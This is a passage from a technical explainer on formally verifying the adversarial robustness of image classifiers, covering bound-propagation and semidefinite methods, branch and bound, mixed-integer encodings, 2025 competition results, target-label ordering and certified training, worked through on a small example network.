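The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a change in its input, and a ReLU never stretches a change. Multiplying the spectral norms of the hidden layers by the L2 norm of the folded last row therefore gives a valid K for the margin. Chiu and colleagues call this baseline LipNaive.

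In the example, the first layer stretches every input change by a factor of √2 and the folded row (−1, 1) has norm √2, so K = 2. The clean margin is 0.5, so at budget 0.2 the certificate guarantees a margin of at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which is the exact worst case. It proves the property for L2 budgets below 0.25, while the true limit is about 0.255. Folding also matters here, because adding the separate constants for A's and B's logits, 2 and about 2.83, would give a bound of about −0.47, which is too low to prove the property.

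The example is unusually favourable because its first layer stretches all directions equally. In a deep network, the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most, so multiplying the layers' constants usually overestimates how much the whole network can stretch a change. Training can keep the constants small, but without such training the bound is usually too loose to be useful.

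### SDP-CROWN and its successor

Semidefinite programming can describe how units depend on each other. The equation h = ReLU(a) holds exactly when h ≥ 0, h ≥ a and h (h − a) = 0. The products of variables in the last condition make the problem hard. A semidefinite relaxation replaces each product with a new variable, arranges these variables in a matrix M, and requires M to be positive semidefinite, meaning that v·Mv ≥ 0 for every vector v. Every matrix of actual products is positive semidefinite, so the relaxation is sound. It also suits L2 budgets, since they limit a sum of squares.

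The matrix has an entry for every pair of units, and solution time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. Chiu and colleagues put the practical limit at about 10,000 neurons, even with good solvers and hardware.

Their method, SDP-CROWN, uses the semidefinite relaxation on paper instead of solving it for each image. From it they derive a formula for the constant term of a linear bound that holds on a ball. Suppose the pre-activations z lie in a ball with centre ẑ and radius ρ, and c holds the coefficients of the ReLU outputs. Then for any slopes g and any λ > 0,

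c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z − ½ [ λ (ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ ]

where φ_i is the smallest of c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i and 0. The formula adds one parameter, λ, per layer, and gradient ascent can tune it along with the slopes.

In the example, c = (−1, 1), the centre is (0.2, 0.2), and both ρ² and ‖ẑ‖² are 0.08, so the first term in the bracket disappears. Choose g = (−0.75, 0.75) and λ = 1.25. Then φ = (−0.5, 0), and the constant is −½ × 0.25/1.25 = −0.1. The margin is at least

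0.75 (a2 − a1) − 0.1 + 0.5 = 1.5 x2 − 0.2

which is 0.1 at x2 = 0.2. The bound is exact, where lines fitted to the square gave 0.088.

The standard version of SDP-CROWN takes its slopes from α-CROWN and tightens only the constant. In 2026, Chiu and colleagues identified this as one weakness and the shape of the enclosing set as another. In the example, the pre-activations fill a disc, but a typical weight matrix turns a ball into a tilted ellipsoid that is long in some directions and thin in others. SDP-CROWN encloses this ellipsoid in a ball or an axis-aligned ellipsoid, which can be far too wide in the thin directions.

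The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, tunes the slopes freely and keeps the tilted ellipsoid, which it describes as the previous layer's set passed through the weight matrix. Doing this exactly would again require a large semidefinite program for every bound, so the method replaces the matrix condition with a stricter one that a computer can check by summing the absolute values in each row. The bound stays sound, and the calculation runs on a GPU.

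The tests measure verified accuracy, the share of images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves the pairwise property against all nine wrong labels. For the 2025 paper, the researchers retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz constant. The results below are from the 2026 rerun on some of those networks. The neuron counts include the pixels and logits. The last column is the accuracy that remained under a gradient-based attack, which is an upper limit on verified accuracy.

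| Network | Neurons | L2 budget | α-CROWN | LipNaive | SDP-CROWN | Affine-image | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 994 | 1.0 | 1.5% | 29% | 32.5% | 44% | 50.5% |
| MNIST, ConvLarge | 48,858 | 0.3 | 0% | 77% | 79.5% | 82.5% | 84% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B | 15,876 | 24/255 | 0% | 33% | 49.5% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ConvLarge | 65,546 | 8/255 | 2.5% | 47.5% | 63.5% | 66.5% | 72.5% |

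On all four networks, multiplying a few norms proves far more than α-CROWN does, and takes about a second or less. This result reflects the training as much as the verifiers. The retraining also lowers accuracy on clean images. The fully connected network labels only 79% of clean MNIST digits correctly, which is poor for such an easy dataset.

A full semidefinite method can still verify more images when the network is small enough. In the 2025 tests, a method of this kind called BM-Full verified 53% of images on the fully connected network, where the ceiling was 54%, while SDP-CROWN verified 32.5%. BM-Full took about 0.3 hours per image, compared with 2.5 seconds for SDP-CROWN, and was too slow for the other networks in the comparison.

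Networks trained without the Lipschitz constraint are a harder test, and LipNaive verified 0% of images on each of the five that Chiu and colleagues tried in 2026. On an MNIST network trained against attacks, with a budget of 0.25, the original SDP-CROWN verified 33% of images and the affine-image version verified 90.5%, close to the ceiling of 98.5%. On a similarly trained CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 32/255, the verified share rose from 9% to 39.5%, against a ceiling of 63.5%. For the 24% of images between those last two figures, the attack found no counterexample and the bound gave no proof. Adding branch and bound raised the verified share to 49%.

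## Deciding the property and finding counterexamples

A positive lower bound on the margin proves the pairwise property. If the bound is zero or negative, a verifier can search for a counterexample, tighten the bound, or stop without deciding the property.

### Two bounds and three answers

While it runs, a verifier has two numbers on either side of the true minimum margin. The lower bound L comes from a relaxation of the network. The upper bound U is the smallest margin on any image the verifier has tried so far. Together they determine the answer:

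- If L > 0, the property is proved.
- If U ≤ 0, the property is violated, and the image that gave U is the counterexample.
- If L ≤ 0 < U, the property is still undecided.

A verifier that runs out of time in the third case returns "unknown". The user then has no guarantee, but can allow more time or try a smaller perturbation budget.

An attack that minimises the plain difference z_y − z_t is a cheap way to lower U.

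In the example network, with target B and an L-infinity budget of 0.3, both hidden units are active at the original image (0.6, 0.4). The margin there is 2 x2 − 0.3, so only the second pixel matters. An attack that moves pixels by the full budget against the margin's gradient first goes to (0.6, 0.1), where the second hidden unit is off, A and B tie at 1.0, and the margin depends on both pixels. The next step brightens the first pixel and reaches (0.9, 0.1), where the margin is −0.1, so the verifier can return this image and stop.

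With a budget of 0.2, the same attack reaches (0.6, 0.2), where the margin is 0.1. It finds no smaller margin, so U stays at 0.1 and the answer depends on the lower bound.

Verifiers usually run the attack first, since it is fast and no proof can succeed if a counterexample exists. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes this order for α,β-CROWN, which tries an attack, then a quick bound without case splits, and finally branch and bound. How often it needs branch and bound depends on the network. On one CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN settled 83 of 200 queries, 32 of them with proofs that needed branch and bound. On a TinyImageNet network, it settled 129 queries, 116 of them with such proofs.

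A failed attack does not prove that the property holds. SobolBox, a tool in the 2025 verification competition, samples inputs, refines the most extreme outputs, and can answer that a property holds if it finds no violation. Kaulen and colleagues quote its developer, who calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". When the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance in checking counterexamples, they counted 437 of SobolBox's answers in the main track as wrong or as lacking a valid counterexample.

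### Branch and bound on the example network

Branch and bound splits the input set into parts and computes a lower bound for each. The smallest of these is a lower bound for the whole set. The verifier discards any part with a positive bound and splits the others again.

If the verifier uses lower lines of slope 1 with the earlier budget of 0.2, its bound on the whole box is 0 and the attack's best margin is 0.1, so the property is undecided. Both pre-activations range from −0.2 to 0.6, so each ReLU could be active or inactive. The verifier splits on the sign of the first pre-activation, a1 = x1 − x2.

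**When the first ReLU is inactive (a1 ≤ 0)**, h1 = 0, so the margin is h2 + 0.5. Since h2 is never negative, the margin is at least 0.5.

**First ReLU active (a1 ≥ 0).** Here h1 = x1 − x2 exactly, so the loose upper line is no longer necessary. With slope 1 for the second unit,

h2 − h1 + 0.5 ≥ (x1 + x2 − 0.8) − (x1 − x2) + 0.5 = 2 x2 − 0.3

and since x2 is at least 0.2, the margin is at least 0.1.

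Every allowed image belongs to one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.1 everywhere, which proves the property. The proof did not require splitting the second ReLU. The lower bound also equals the attack's margin, so 0.1 is the exact minimum.

The same split proves the property for every budget below 0.25, the true limit. Without a split, even the best choice of lines proves it only for budgets below about 0.222.

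Suppose the attack had missed the counterexample at a budget of 0.3. The unsplit bound with slope 1 is −0.3. After the split, the inactive case still has a bound of 0.5, and the active case has 2 x2 − 0.3 ≥ −0.1. The verifier can then run the real network on an image where the bound reaches its minimum. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Lu and Kumar, 2019) obtains its upper bounds this way, by evaluating the network at the image that the linear-programming solver returns.

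In the example, the bound is −0.1 for every image with x2 = 0.1. If the solver returns (0.9, 0.1), that image is a counterexample. If it returns (0.3, 0.1), the real margin is 0.3, because the slope-1 line gave the second unit a value of −0.4 where the real unit outputs 0. The verifier then also splits the second ReLU. After that split, no relaxation remains, and any image at which a subproblem reaches its minimum has a real margin of −0.1.

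Branch and bound is complete for ReLU networks for the same reason. Once the verifier has fixed the sign of every unit, the network is linear and linear programming finds the exact minimum. With n undecided units there are up to 2^n such cases, so the method is practical only if most branches end early.

The stopping rule must account for ties. Lu and Kumar's method stops when the lower bound is above zero or when some input has a negative output. At a budget of 0.25, the minimum margin in the example is exactly 0, so neither condition ever holds. A verifier that accepts a margin of zero as a counterexample can stop at (0.65, 0.15).

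### Choosing what to split

At a budget of 0.24, splitting the first ReLU proves the property immediately, with a bound of 0.02. If the verifier splits the second ReLU instead, the half where that unit is active still has a bound of about −0.04, even with the best lines, so the verifier must then split the first ReLU anyway. In a network with thousands of undecided units, poor early choices can multiply the work in all later branches.

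A split also restricts the images in each branch, and a good verifier uses that restriction. Suppose the verifier splits the second ReLU at a budget of 0.2. In the inactive case, a2 = x1 + x2 − 0.8 ≤ 0. With h2 = 0 and the usual upper line for h1, the margin is at least 0.35 − 0.75 (x1 − x2). Over the whole box, this bound falls to −0.1 at (0.8, 0.2), but that image has a2 = 0.2, so it doesn't belong to this case.

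The solution is to add β a2, where β ≥ 0 is another multiplier. Since a2 is at most zero in this branch, the added term cannot raise the expression, so the result is still a valid lower bound. With β = 0.75, the bound becomes 1.5 x2 − 0.25, which is at least 0.05 on the box. These multipliers are the β in β-CROWN, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles split constraints.

A verifier can also split the input box. At a budget of 0.2, splitting the second pixel's range into 0.2 to 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.6 proves the property. In the lower half, x1 is never below x2, so the first ReLU is always active and the bound is 0.1. In the upper half, the bound is about 0.37.

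Splitting the input ranges works well with two pixels, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and halving each range once would produce 2^3072 boxes. Lu and Kumar report, from an earlier comparison by Bunel and others, that splitting the input works better than splitting ReLUs only on small networks with few inputs. α,β-CROWN still offers input splitting, mainly for such problems. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains how the tool divides the input box into many pieces and bounds them in parallel.

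For ReLU splits, the most thorough rule is strong branching. The verifier tries every candidate, computes the bounds that would result, and keeps the split that improves them most. This needs few branches, but each decision takes a great deal of computation. BaBSR estimates the improvement with a formula, which takes less computation. Filtered Smart Branching (FSB) uses BaBSR's scores to make a shortlist, then tries one split on each shortlisted candidate.

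### Encoding a ReLU with a yes-or-no variable

Instead of managing the cases itself, a verifier can describe the whole problem to a mixed-integer solver. Suppose a ReLU's input a lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Add a variable d that must be 0 or 1, and impose four linear constraints on the output h:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ a
- h ≤ u d
- h ≤ a − l (1 − d)

If d = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ a. Since h ≥ a and h ≥ 0, it follows that h = a and a ≥ 0. If d = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and a ≤ 0. The constraints therefore describe the ReLU exactly. If the sign of a is already known, the unit doesn't need the extra variable d.

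The rest of the query is linear too. The layers between ReLUs are linear equations, an L-infinity budget gives two inequalities per pixel, and the attacker's goal for one target t is z_t ≥ z_y. The solver either finds values that satisfy all these constraints and the ReLUs, which include a counterexample image, or proves the property by showing that no such values exist. Alternatively, it can minimise z_y − z_t to find the exact minimum margin.

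Mixed-integer solvers also use branch and bound. They start by letting each d take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem a linear program. In the example at a budget of 0.2, the constraints on h1 become h1 ≤ 0.6 d and h1 ≤ a1 + 0.2 − 0.2 d. These allow the largest h1 when d = (a1 + 0.2)/0.8, which gives h1 ≤ 0.75 a1 + 0.15. This is the upper line of the triangle from the previous section, so the solver starts from the same bound of 0.05. Fixing d at 0 or 1 is the same as splitting the ReLU.

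Wider limits l and u slow solving because they enlarge the triangles, so verifiers narrow them before the main search. For smaller networks, α,β-CROWN combines a mixed-integer encoding with the tight limits from its own bound propagation.

### Choosing target labels in MIPVerify

MIPVerify, a verifier written in Julia, uses a mixed-integer solver to find the closest image that gets a chosen label. The user can specify one target label, a list of acceptable targets, or every label except one. The target label must score at least as high as every other class, so the query checks whether a targeted attack can succeed, not the pairwise property of the true and target logits.

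A tutorial notebook for the tool applies it to a handwritten 7 from MNIST and a small example network. To make the network output 8, an attacker must change some pixel by at least 0.104, while a change of 0.046 is enough to make it output 9. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.05 can therefore make the network classify this 7 as a 9 but not as an 8.

| Query on the same image | Smallest change | Solving time |
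|---|---|---|
| Target 8, L-infinity | 0.104 | 532 seconds |
| Target 9, L-infinity | 0.046 | 45 seconds |
| Target 8 or 9, L-infinity | 0.046 | 24 seconds |
| Any wrong label, L-infinity | 0.046 | 102 seconds |
| Target 9, L2 | 0.705 | 815 seconds |

Computing the minimum distance shows whether the attack can succeed at any given budget, but checking a single budget can be faster. With an L-infinity budget of 0.03 and target 9, the solver took 0.23 seconds to find that no solution exists, which proves that the attack fails.

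The log from one of these runs shows how the two bounds converge. The run had 60 yes-or-no variables, which allow about 10^18 combinations. The solver first found an adversarial image at a distance of 0.497. After 15 seconds it had found one at 0.054, but had proved only that none was closer than 0.0045. It found the best image, at 0.0461, after 38 seconds, when the proved lower limit was 0.0325. It spent the remaining 14 seconds proving that no closer image existed. In total it explored 3,276 subproblems (nodes).

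The early images were adversarial examples, but the first was more than ten times as far away as the closest one. Someone who had only the first image would have greatly overestimated the network's robustness.

### Evidence from single-target properties

Lu and Kumar, of the OVAL group at Oxford, built one of the larger collections of pairwise properties, using CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. For each correctly classified image, they picked one wrong label at random. The property required the true label's logit to stay strictly above the wrong label's for every image within an L-infinity budget of the original.

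They chose each budget to make the problem difficult. A small budget makes the proof easy because it fixes the sign of most ReLUs, and a large one usually makes a counterexample easy to find. So they searched for values in between by repeatedly running a verifier with the BaBSR rule, and kept only budgets at which it either proved the property or ran out of time.

This gave 1,666 properties for their main network, which has two convolutional and two fully connected layers. They labelled a property easy if BaBSR solved it within 800 seconds, medium if it took up to 2,400 seconds, and hard if it took longer or timed out at one hour.

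Their new method trained a second neural network to imitate strong branching at much lower cost. They compared it with BaBSR and with MIPplanet, a mixed-integer method:

| Method | Average time, easy | Average time, medium | Average time, hard | Hard properties timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 545 s | 1,370 s | 3,128 s | 41.3% |
| MIPplanet | 1,499 s | 2,241 s | 2,251 s | 46.2% |
| Learned rule | 273 s | 592 s | 1,577 s | 21.6% |
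| Learned rule, adjusted during each run | 209 s | 556 s | 1,369 s | 18.3% |

The learned rule roughly halved the time because it needed fewer splits. On medium properties that every method solved, it used 583 branches on average, compared with 1,405 for BaBSR. It also worked on two larger networks without retraining.

The selection of properties favours BaBSR in the first two groups, where by definition it can't time out. It works against BaBSR in the hard group, which includes only properties that were slow for BaBSR. This may explain why MIPplanet has a lower average time there despite timing out slightly more often.

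These results also don't show how often a randomly chosen target is safe from attack, because Lu and Kumar discarded budgets at which BaBSR found a counterexample. The collection tests how quickly verifiers can prove difficult properties. It is of little use for measuring how well they find violations, although some of the timed-out properties may be false.

### Looking further ahead

FSB tries one split on each shortlisted unit. Davis and colleagues extended this in 2026 by simulating a second split after the first, since a unit that looks promising may lead to difficult subproblems. The extra simulations take a lot of computation, so the team ran them only near the top of the search, where a poor decision affects the most branches.

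Their headline result is up to 57% more solved problems. With Marabou, a verifier that runs on ordinary processors, lookahead increased the number of solved problems from 30 to 47 out of 235 on a benchmark called NAP. NAP describes its inputs by which hidden units are active, so this gain doesn't directly concern attacks with a pixel budget. On four MNIST networks with the same base rule, the change ranged from one fewer solved problem to nine more, out of 500.

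In α,β-CROWN, the main benefit of lookahead was speed. Of the six image networks reported, it solved one additional problem on each of two and none on the other four. Among proofs that needed branch and bound, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%.

Lookahead can waste time on easy problems. In one Marabou run, it increased the time from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of it spent on the simulations. On a much harder problem, it reduced the time from 538 to 66 seconds.

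### Results from the 2025 competition

VNN-COMP is the broadest comparison of current tools. In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, lost 150 for an incorrect answer, and scored nothing for an undecided problem. Tools still had to finish within the time limit, but they no longer earned a bonus for speed. The organisers scaled each benchmark's scores so that the best tool received 100 points.

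The organisers published two rankings. In the main one, a counterexample counted only if it violated the property on their computer with no tolerance. The other allowed a tolerance of one millionth, because rounding can differ between machines. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, PyRAT and CORA took the first four places, in that order, in both rankings. NNV finished ahead of nnenum in the main ranking but behind it in the other, and SobolBox came last in both.

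Three benchmarks in the main track tested image classifiers against small pixel changes. Each query covered all the wrong labels together, so a violation could involve any of them. The table uses the ranking with the tolerance. Each cell gives the number of properties proved, followed by the number violated.

| Tool | CIFAR-100, 200 queries | TinyImageNet, 200 queries | CORA benchmark, 180 queries |
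|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100, 29 | 137, 38 | 22, 131 |
| NeuralSAT | 87, 25 (4 wrong) | 116, 37 (1 wrong) | 21, 131 |
| PyRAT | 61, 25 | 68, 35 | 20, 128 |
| CORA | 0, 10 | 0, 5 | 19, 124 |
| NNV | 171, 0 (19 wrong) | 0, 1 | 19, 57 |
| nnenum | did not enter | did not enter | 19, 4 |

The best tool left 71 CIFAR-100 queries undecided, along with 25 on TinyImageNet and 27 on the CORA benchmark. The first two benchmarks allowed 100 seconds per query and used residual networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed those two benchmarks, removed images that the basic CROWN method could verify. The remaining images were therefore harder than average, so the counts don't show the share of images on which a classifier is robust.

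NNV's CIFAR-100 result needs particular caution. In the main ranking, it received credit for 190 proofs and took first place on that benchmark, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 29 counterexamples. The benchmark had only 200 queries, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least 19. Under the tolerance rule, the organisers counted 19 of NNV's proofs as wrong. NNV's developers say one of the methods they used gives only probabilistic guarantees, but Kaulen and colleagues don't specify which benchmarks it ran on.

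Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, consists of false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find with ordinary attacks. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50. NeuralSAT found 30 but reported proofs of 12 other properties, and CORA found none and reported 18 proofs. The α,β-CROWN team proposed this benchmark too, which may have helped its tool, but the reported proofs are still errors because every property has a known counterexample.

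Whether a verifier can decide a property depends on more than the network's size. In the extended track, α,β-CROWN settled all 18 queries on VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, proving 17 and refuting one. Some of those queries let the attacker change only one pixel. On two small vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each, where every pixel could change by 1/255, α,β-CROWN proved 125 of 200 properties and left 75 undecided.

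## From one target to every target

A proof for one target does not cover the other wrong labels. An untargeted attack succeeds if any wrong label's logit reaches the true label's, so ruling it out requires a proof for every target.

### Joining the pairwise properties

With K classes, robustness to untargeted attacks consists of K − 1 pairwise properties joined by "and":

z_y(x) − z_k(x) > 0 for every class k other than y and every image x in the input set.

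If the constraint holds for every target label, the true label has the highest logit on every allowed image. If it fails for any target, the counterexample is a successful untargeted attack. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020) state this equivalence as a proposition in *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* and call it straightforward.

In the example network, the limits are 0.25 for target B and 0.175 for target C, so the classifier is robust around the original image only at L-infinity budgets below 0.175. Likewise, if a verifier certifies a radius for each wrong label, the smallest of these is a certified radius against untargeted attacks.

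*Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Guo, Wan and colleagues, 2021) splits the problem differently. It requires, for each wrong label, that the network never outputs that label. This means that a targeted attack fails, which is not the same as the pairwise property. For a single target the two requirements can disagree, as they do for B at a budget of 0.3. Over all targets they agree, because some class must have the highest logit, and if no wrong label ever does, the true label always does. For the same reason, the weighted-average proofs described earlier establish untargeted robustness, but only if there is one for every wrong label.

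A VNN-LIB file describes the counterexample, so "and" becomes "or". For the example network, the output part is:

```
(assert (or (>= Y_1 Y_0)
            (>= Y_2 Y_0)))
```

Writing two separate assertions instead would be a mistake, because the solver would then look for an image on which the logits of B and C both reach the logit of A, and no such image exists at budgets below 0.25. At a budget of 0.2 it would return unsat, which looks like a proof of robustness, although (0.8, 0.2) gets label C.

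The terminology can also mislead. In their robustness property, Brix and colleagues use "target class" t for the class that the network should keep, not the one the attacker wants.

A classifier is robust around an input if the verifier proves that the attack fails for every wrong target, and it is not robust if the verifier finds a counterexample for any of them. Otherwise, its robustness is undecided. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (Geng, Le and colleagues, 2022), the verifier Marabou checked a handwritten 1 at an L-infinity budget of 0.2. It found counterexamples for three wrong digits and timed out on at least five others. The counterexamples show that the classifier is not robust to untargeted attacks on this image, but it remains unknown whether a targeted attack could succeed for the digits that timed out.

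### The cost, and what the proofs can share

A ten-class classifier needs 9 proofs per image and a thousand-class classifier needs 999. MNIST has ten classes and 10,000 test images, so there are 90,000 properties to check at each perturbation budget.

Some benchmarks reduce computation by checking only one target per image. Geng and colleagues follow a CIFAR-10 scenario from the 2021 verification competition in which the target is always the next class in the list. For a picture of a cat, the target is "deer", so the query doesn't check whether the image can be misclassified as "dog". The number of properties proved on such a benchmark therefore doesn't measure how many images are robust.

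Much of the work doesn't depend on the target. The ranges of the hidden units depend only on the network and the input set, so a verifier can compute them once and use them for every wrong label. Fast-Lin, the bound-propagation method in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), can share the rest of the calculation too. It starts from the last layer's weight matrix, which has one row per output, and multiplies it backwards through the layers to get linear bounds in terms of the pixels. If each row holds the difference between the true label's weights and a wrong label's, one backward pass bounds all K − 1 margins.

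For the example network, the folded last layer has two rows:

- A minus B: −h1 + h2 + 0.5
- A minus C: −2 h1 + h2 + 0.9

At a budget of 0.2, both pre-activations range from −0.2 to 0.6 whatever the target. Fast-Lin gives the upper and lower lines of each undecided ReLU the same slope, here 0.75. The resulting lower bounds are 0.05 for B and −0.15 for C, so one calculation proves the property for B but leaves the one for C undecided. The rows don't interact, so a GPU can process them as a batch.

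However, sharing everything across targets can loosen the bounds. The best lower slope at this budget is 0.75 for B but 1 for C, where it raises C's bound from −0.15 to −0.1, the exact minimum. A verifier that tunes its slopes should therefore keep a separate set for each target. Branch and bound should likewise treat targets separately, because a split that finishes the proof for one target may do little for another.

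### How the certified radius depends on the target

Researchers who report results for one target per image usually choose the runner-up (the wrong label with the highest logit on the original image), a random wrong label, or the least likely label. The runner-up is not always the easiest target for an attacker to reach. For a linear classifier, the critical budget for a target is the original margin between the true and target logits, divided by the dual norm of the difference between their weight vectors. A class with a larger margin than the runner-up can therefore have a smaller critical budget if the dual norm of its weight difference is large enough.

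This happens in the example network, where B is the runner-up and C the least likely label, but C's logit reaches A's before B's does. Checking only the runner-up would give a robustness limit of 0.25 instead of 0.175.

CROWN, described in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), generalises Fast-Lin by letting the two lines have different slopes. With the area-minimising rule, the lower slope in the example is again 1. Working out both methods by hand gives these radii:

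| Target | Norm | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the runner-up | L-infinity | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.250 |
| C, the least likely | L-infinity | 0.165 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| B, the runner-up | L2 | 0.244 | 0.239 | 0.255 |
| C, the least likely | L2 | 0.214 | 0.217 | 0.221 |

Fast-Lin certifies a larger radius than CROWN for target B, but a smaller one for target C. CROWN certifies the larger radius against untargeted attacks, because that radius is the smaller of the two targeted radii. The choice of target also matters more in L-infinity, where the exact limit for B is 43% larger than for C, than in L2, where it is 15% larger. Near the limit, A's lead over C depends on both pixels, and an L-infinity budget lets the attacker change both by the full amount.

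On real networks, a loose bound can hide such differences. Weng and colleagues found that their certified radii on small networks were two to three times smaller than the exact minimum distances from Reluplex, a complete verifier, although their methods ran more than 10,000 times faster. If a table from that period gives one target twice the radius of another, the first target may be harder to reach, or its bound may just be tighter. CROWN improved on Fast-Lin's radii by up to 26%, which would not close a gap of that size.

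CLEVER, a robustness score from the same year, estimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example using extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large samples. Weng and colleagues found the score close to the true minimum distance, but it can't serve as a lower bound in a proof because it is only an estimate.

When a solver can compute exact distances, they avoid this problem. In the MIPVerify tutorial, the nearest image labelled 9 was as close to the handwritten 7 as the nearest image with any wrong label, so the distance for target 9 alone set the limit for the untargeted attack.

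### Which target to check first

A counterexample to any pairwise property also disproves untargeted robustness, so the verifier can skip the remaining targets. It should therefore start with the target whose property is most likely to be false.

Wan and colleagues choose the order from a quick calculation of the range of every logit over the input set. Their method then works as follows:

1. Discard each wrong label whose highest possible logit is below the true label's lowest possible logit.
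2. Sort the other labels by their highest possible logit, largest first.
3. Pass them one at a time to an existing verifier, and stop at the first counterexample.

They calculate the ranges with linear bounds, but plain intervals are enough to show the idea on the example network. At a budget of 0.2, A's logit is at least 0.5, B's is at most 1.2 and C's is at most 1.4. C has the higher upper bound, so the verifier checks it first, finds a counterexample such as (0.8, 0.2), and never has to check B. Sorting by the logits of the original image would have put B first and led to an unnecessary proof. At a budget of 0.05, A's logit is at least 0.7, while B's is at most 0.6 and C's at most 0.5. Both upper bounds are below A's lower bound, so the first step rules out both targets and proves robustness.

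Comparing separate ranges is a crude test. In the example, it discards both targets only at budgets below 0.0625, while bounding the two folded margins with the same interval arithmetic would discard both at budgets below 0.125.

Wan and colleagues added their method to three verifiers and tested them on 100 MNIST images and three fully connected networks. The largest speed-up was 36-fold, for MIPVerify on the smallest network, which has 48 hidden units. At a budget of 1, evidently on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, the total time fell from 84 to 2.3 seconds. The speed-up shrank quickly as the budget grew. At a budget of 5 the time fell from 527 to 348 seconds, and at 11 the method barely changed it.

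In some runs the method made verification slower. With Neurify, which alternates between bounding and refining, the time on the largest network rose by 24% at a budget of 7. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because separate runs can't reuse each other's intermediate results. But Neurify stops after a fixed number of refinements, and a better order sometimes let it finish within that limit. On the smallest network at a budget of 7, it proved 49 images robust instead of 44.

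The comparison also exposed a flaw in Neurify's counts. On one network it reported all 100 images as robust at the smallest budget, although the network classified only 98 of them correctly. Neurify didn't check whether the original classification was correct, so it counted an image as robust even if the network always gave it the same wrong label.

Guo and colleagues developed the method further under the name "eager falsification". They rank targets by "label affinity", which is the target's highest possible logit minus the true label's lowest possible logit. The true label's lowest possible logit is the same for every target, so the order is the same as before. They also added a fourth verifier (DeepPoly) and five convolutional networks to the tests.

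Their tests confirm that the right order for checking targets depends on the budget. For one handwritten 7, the network's output on the original image suggests starting with the digit 3. At a budget of 3, the method discards every target. At a budget of 5, three targets remain, with the digit 3 first. At a budget of 7, seven remain, with the digit 9 first. In most of their tests, targets nearer the top of the list were more likely to have a counterexample. In one exception, the fourth target failed more often than the first, which they attribute to loose bounds.

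The headline result is a 218-fold speed-up for DeepZ, a verifier based on zonotopes, on a convolutional network at a budget of 5. The unmodified tool needed 2,362 seconds for 100 images. The sorting step took 10.5 seconds and discarded every target for every image, which left almost no work for DeepZ. Despite the method's name, the speed-up came entirely from proofs that took little compute, since there was nothing to falsify in that run.

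Neurify gives a better measure of what the order itself contributes, because it already discards impossible labels. Its largest speed-up was 4.55-fold. Another convolutional network, with 3,604 ReLUs, shows how DeepZ's advantage disappears as the budget grows:

| Budget | DeepZ alone | With sorting | Images proved robust, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 s | 5 s | 100 |
| 11 | 155 s | 27 s | 95 |
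| 15 | 176 s | 90 s | 89 |
| 25 | 203 s | 209 s | 29 |

Current verifiers such as α,β-CROWN start with an attack and a quick bound, so they probably get much of this saving without a separate sorting step. Guo and colleagues also point out that the targets are independent, so separate machines can check them in parallel.

### When only some targets matter

Some mistakes are much worse than others. If a car's classifier mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign, the car may drive into a junction. Mistaking a speed limit sign for a stop sign is less likely to kill someone, and if a stop sign is mistaken for a give-way sign, the car may still slow down. Guo and colleagues give a similar example, in which a self-driving system can be allowed to confuse a dog with a cat but not with a car.

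This approach is usually called cost-sensitive robustness, as in the title of *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018). A user assigns a cost to each ordered pair of true label and wrong label, with zero for harmless mistakes, and the verifier checks only the pairs with a positive cost. Suppose a classifier distinguishes 40 kinds of sign, eight of which are speed limits. If those eight are the only costly wrong labels for a stop sign, the verifier needs eight proofs for it instead of 39.

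The costs can also bound the damage when some proofs fail. A pairwise proof guarantees that no allowed image gets the target label, so an attacker can cause at most the highest cost among the unproved targets. In the example network at a budget of 0.2, B has a proof and C does not. If mistaking A for B has a cost of 10 and mistaking A for C has a cost of 1, an attacker can cause a cost of at most 1.

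When only some targets matter, the pairwise property can be stricter than necessary. If B is the only harmful label in the example network, the property fails at budgets of 0.25 and above, even though the network still never predicts B because the harmless label C has a higher logit. The query for exact targeted success is the better check in such cases.

### Training on all the margins at once

The verifiers described so far analyze a fixed network. Certified training instead changes the weights to make the pairwise properties easier to prove. It includes the worst-case margins in the training loss, the number that training is meant to reduce.

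For an ordinary image, the standard cross-entropy loss depends only on the margins:

loss = log(1 + the sum of e^(−m_k) over all classes k other than y)

where m_k = z_y − z_k. Every term shrinks as its margin grows. If a lower bound over the whole input set replaces each margin, every term becomes at least as large as it could be on any allowed image. The result is therefore an upper bound on the loss under attack. Training reduces it by raising all K − 1 bounds together, and the lowest bounds have the strongest influence.

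In the example network with a budget of 0.2, the possible inputs to the loss are:

| Margins used | For B | For C | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
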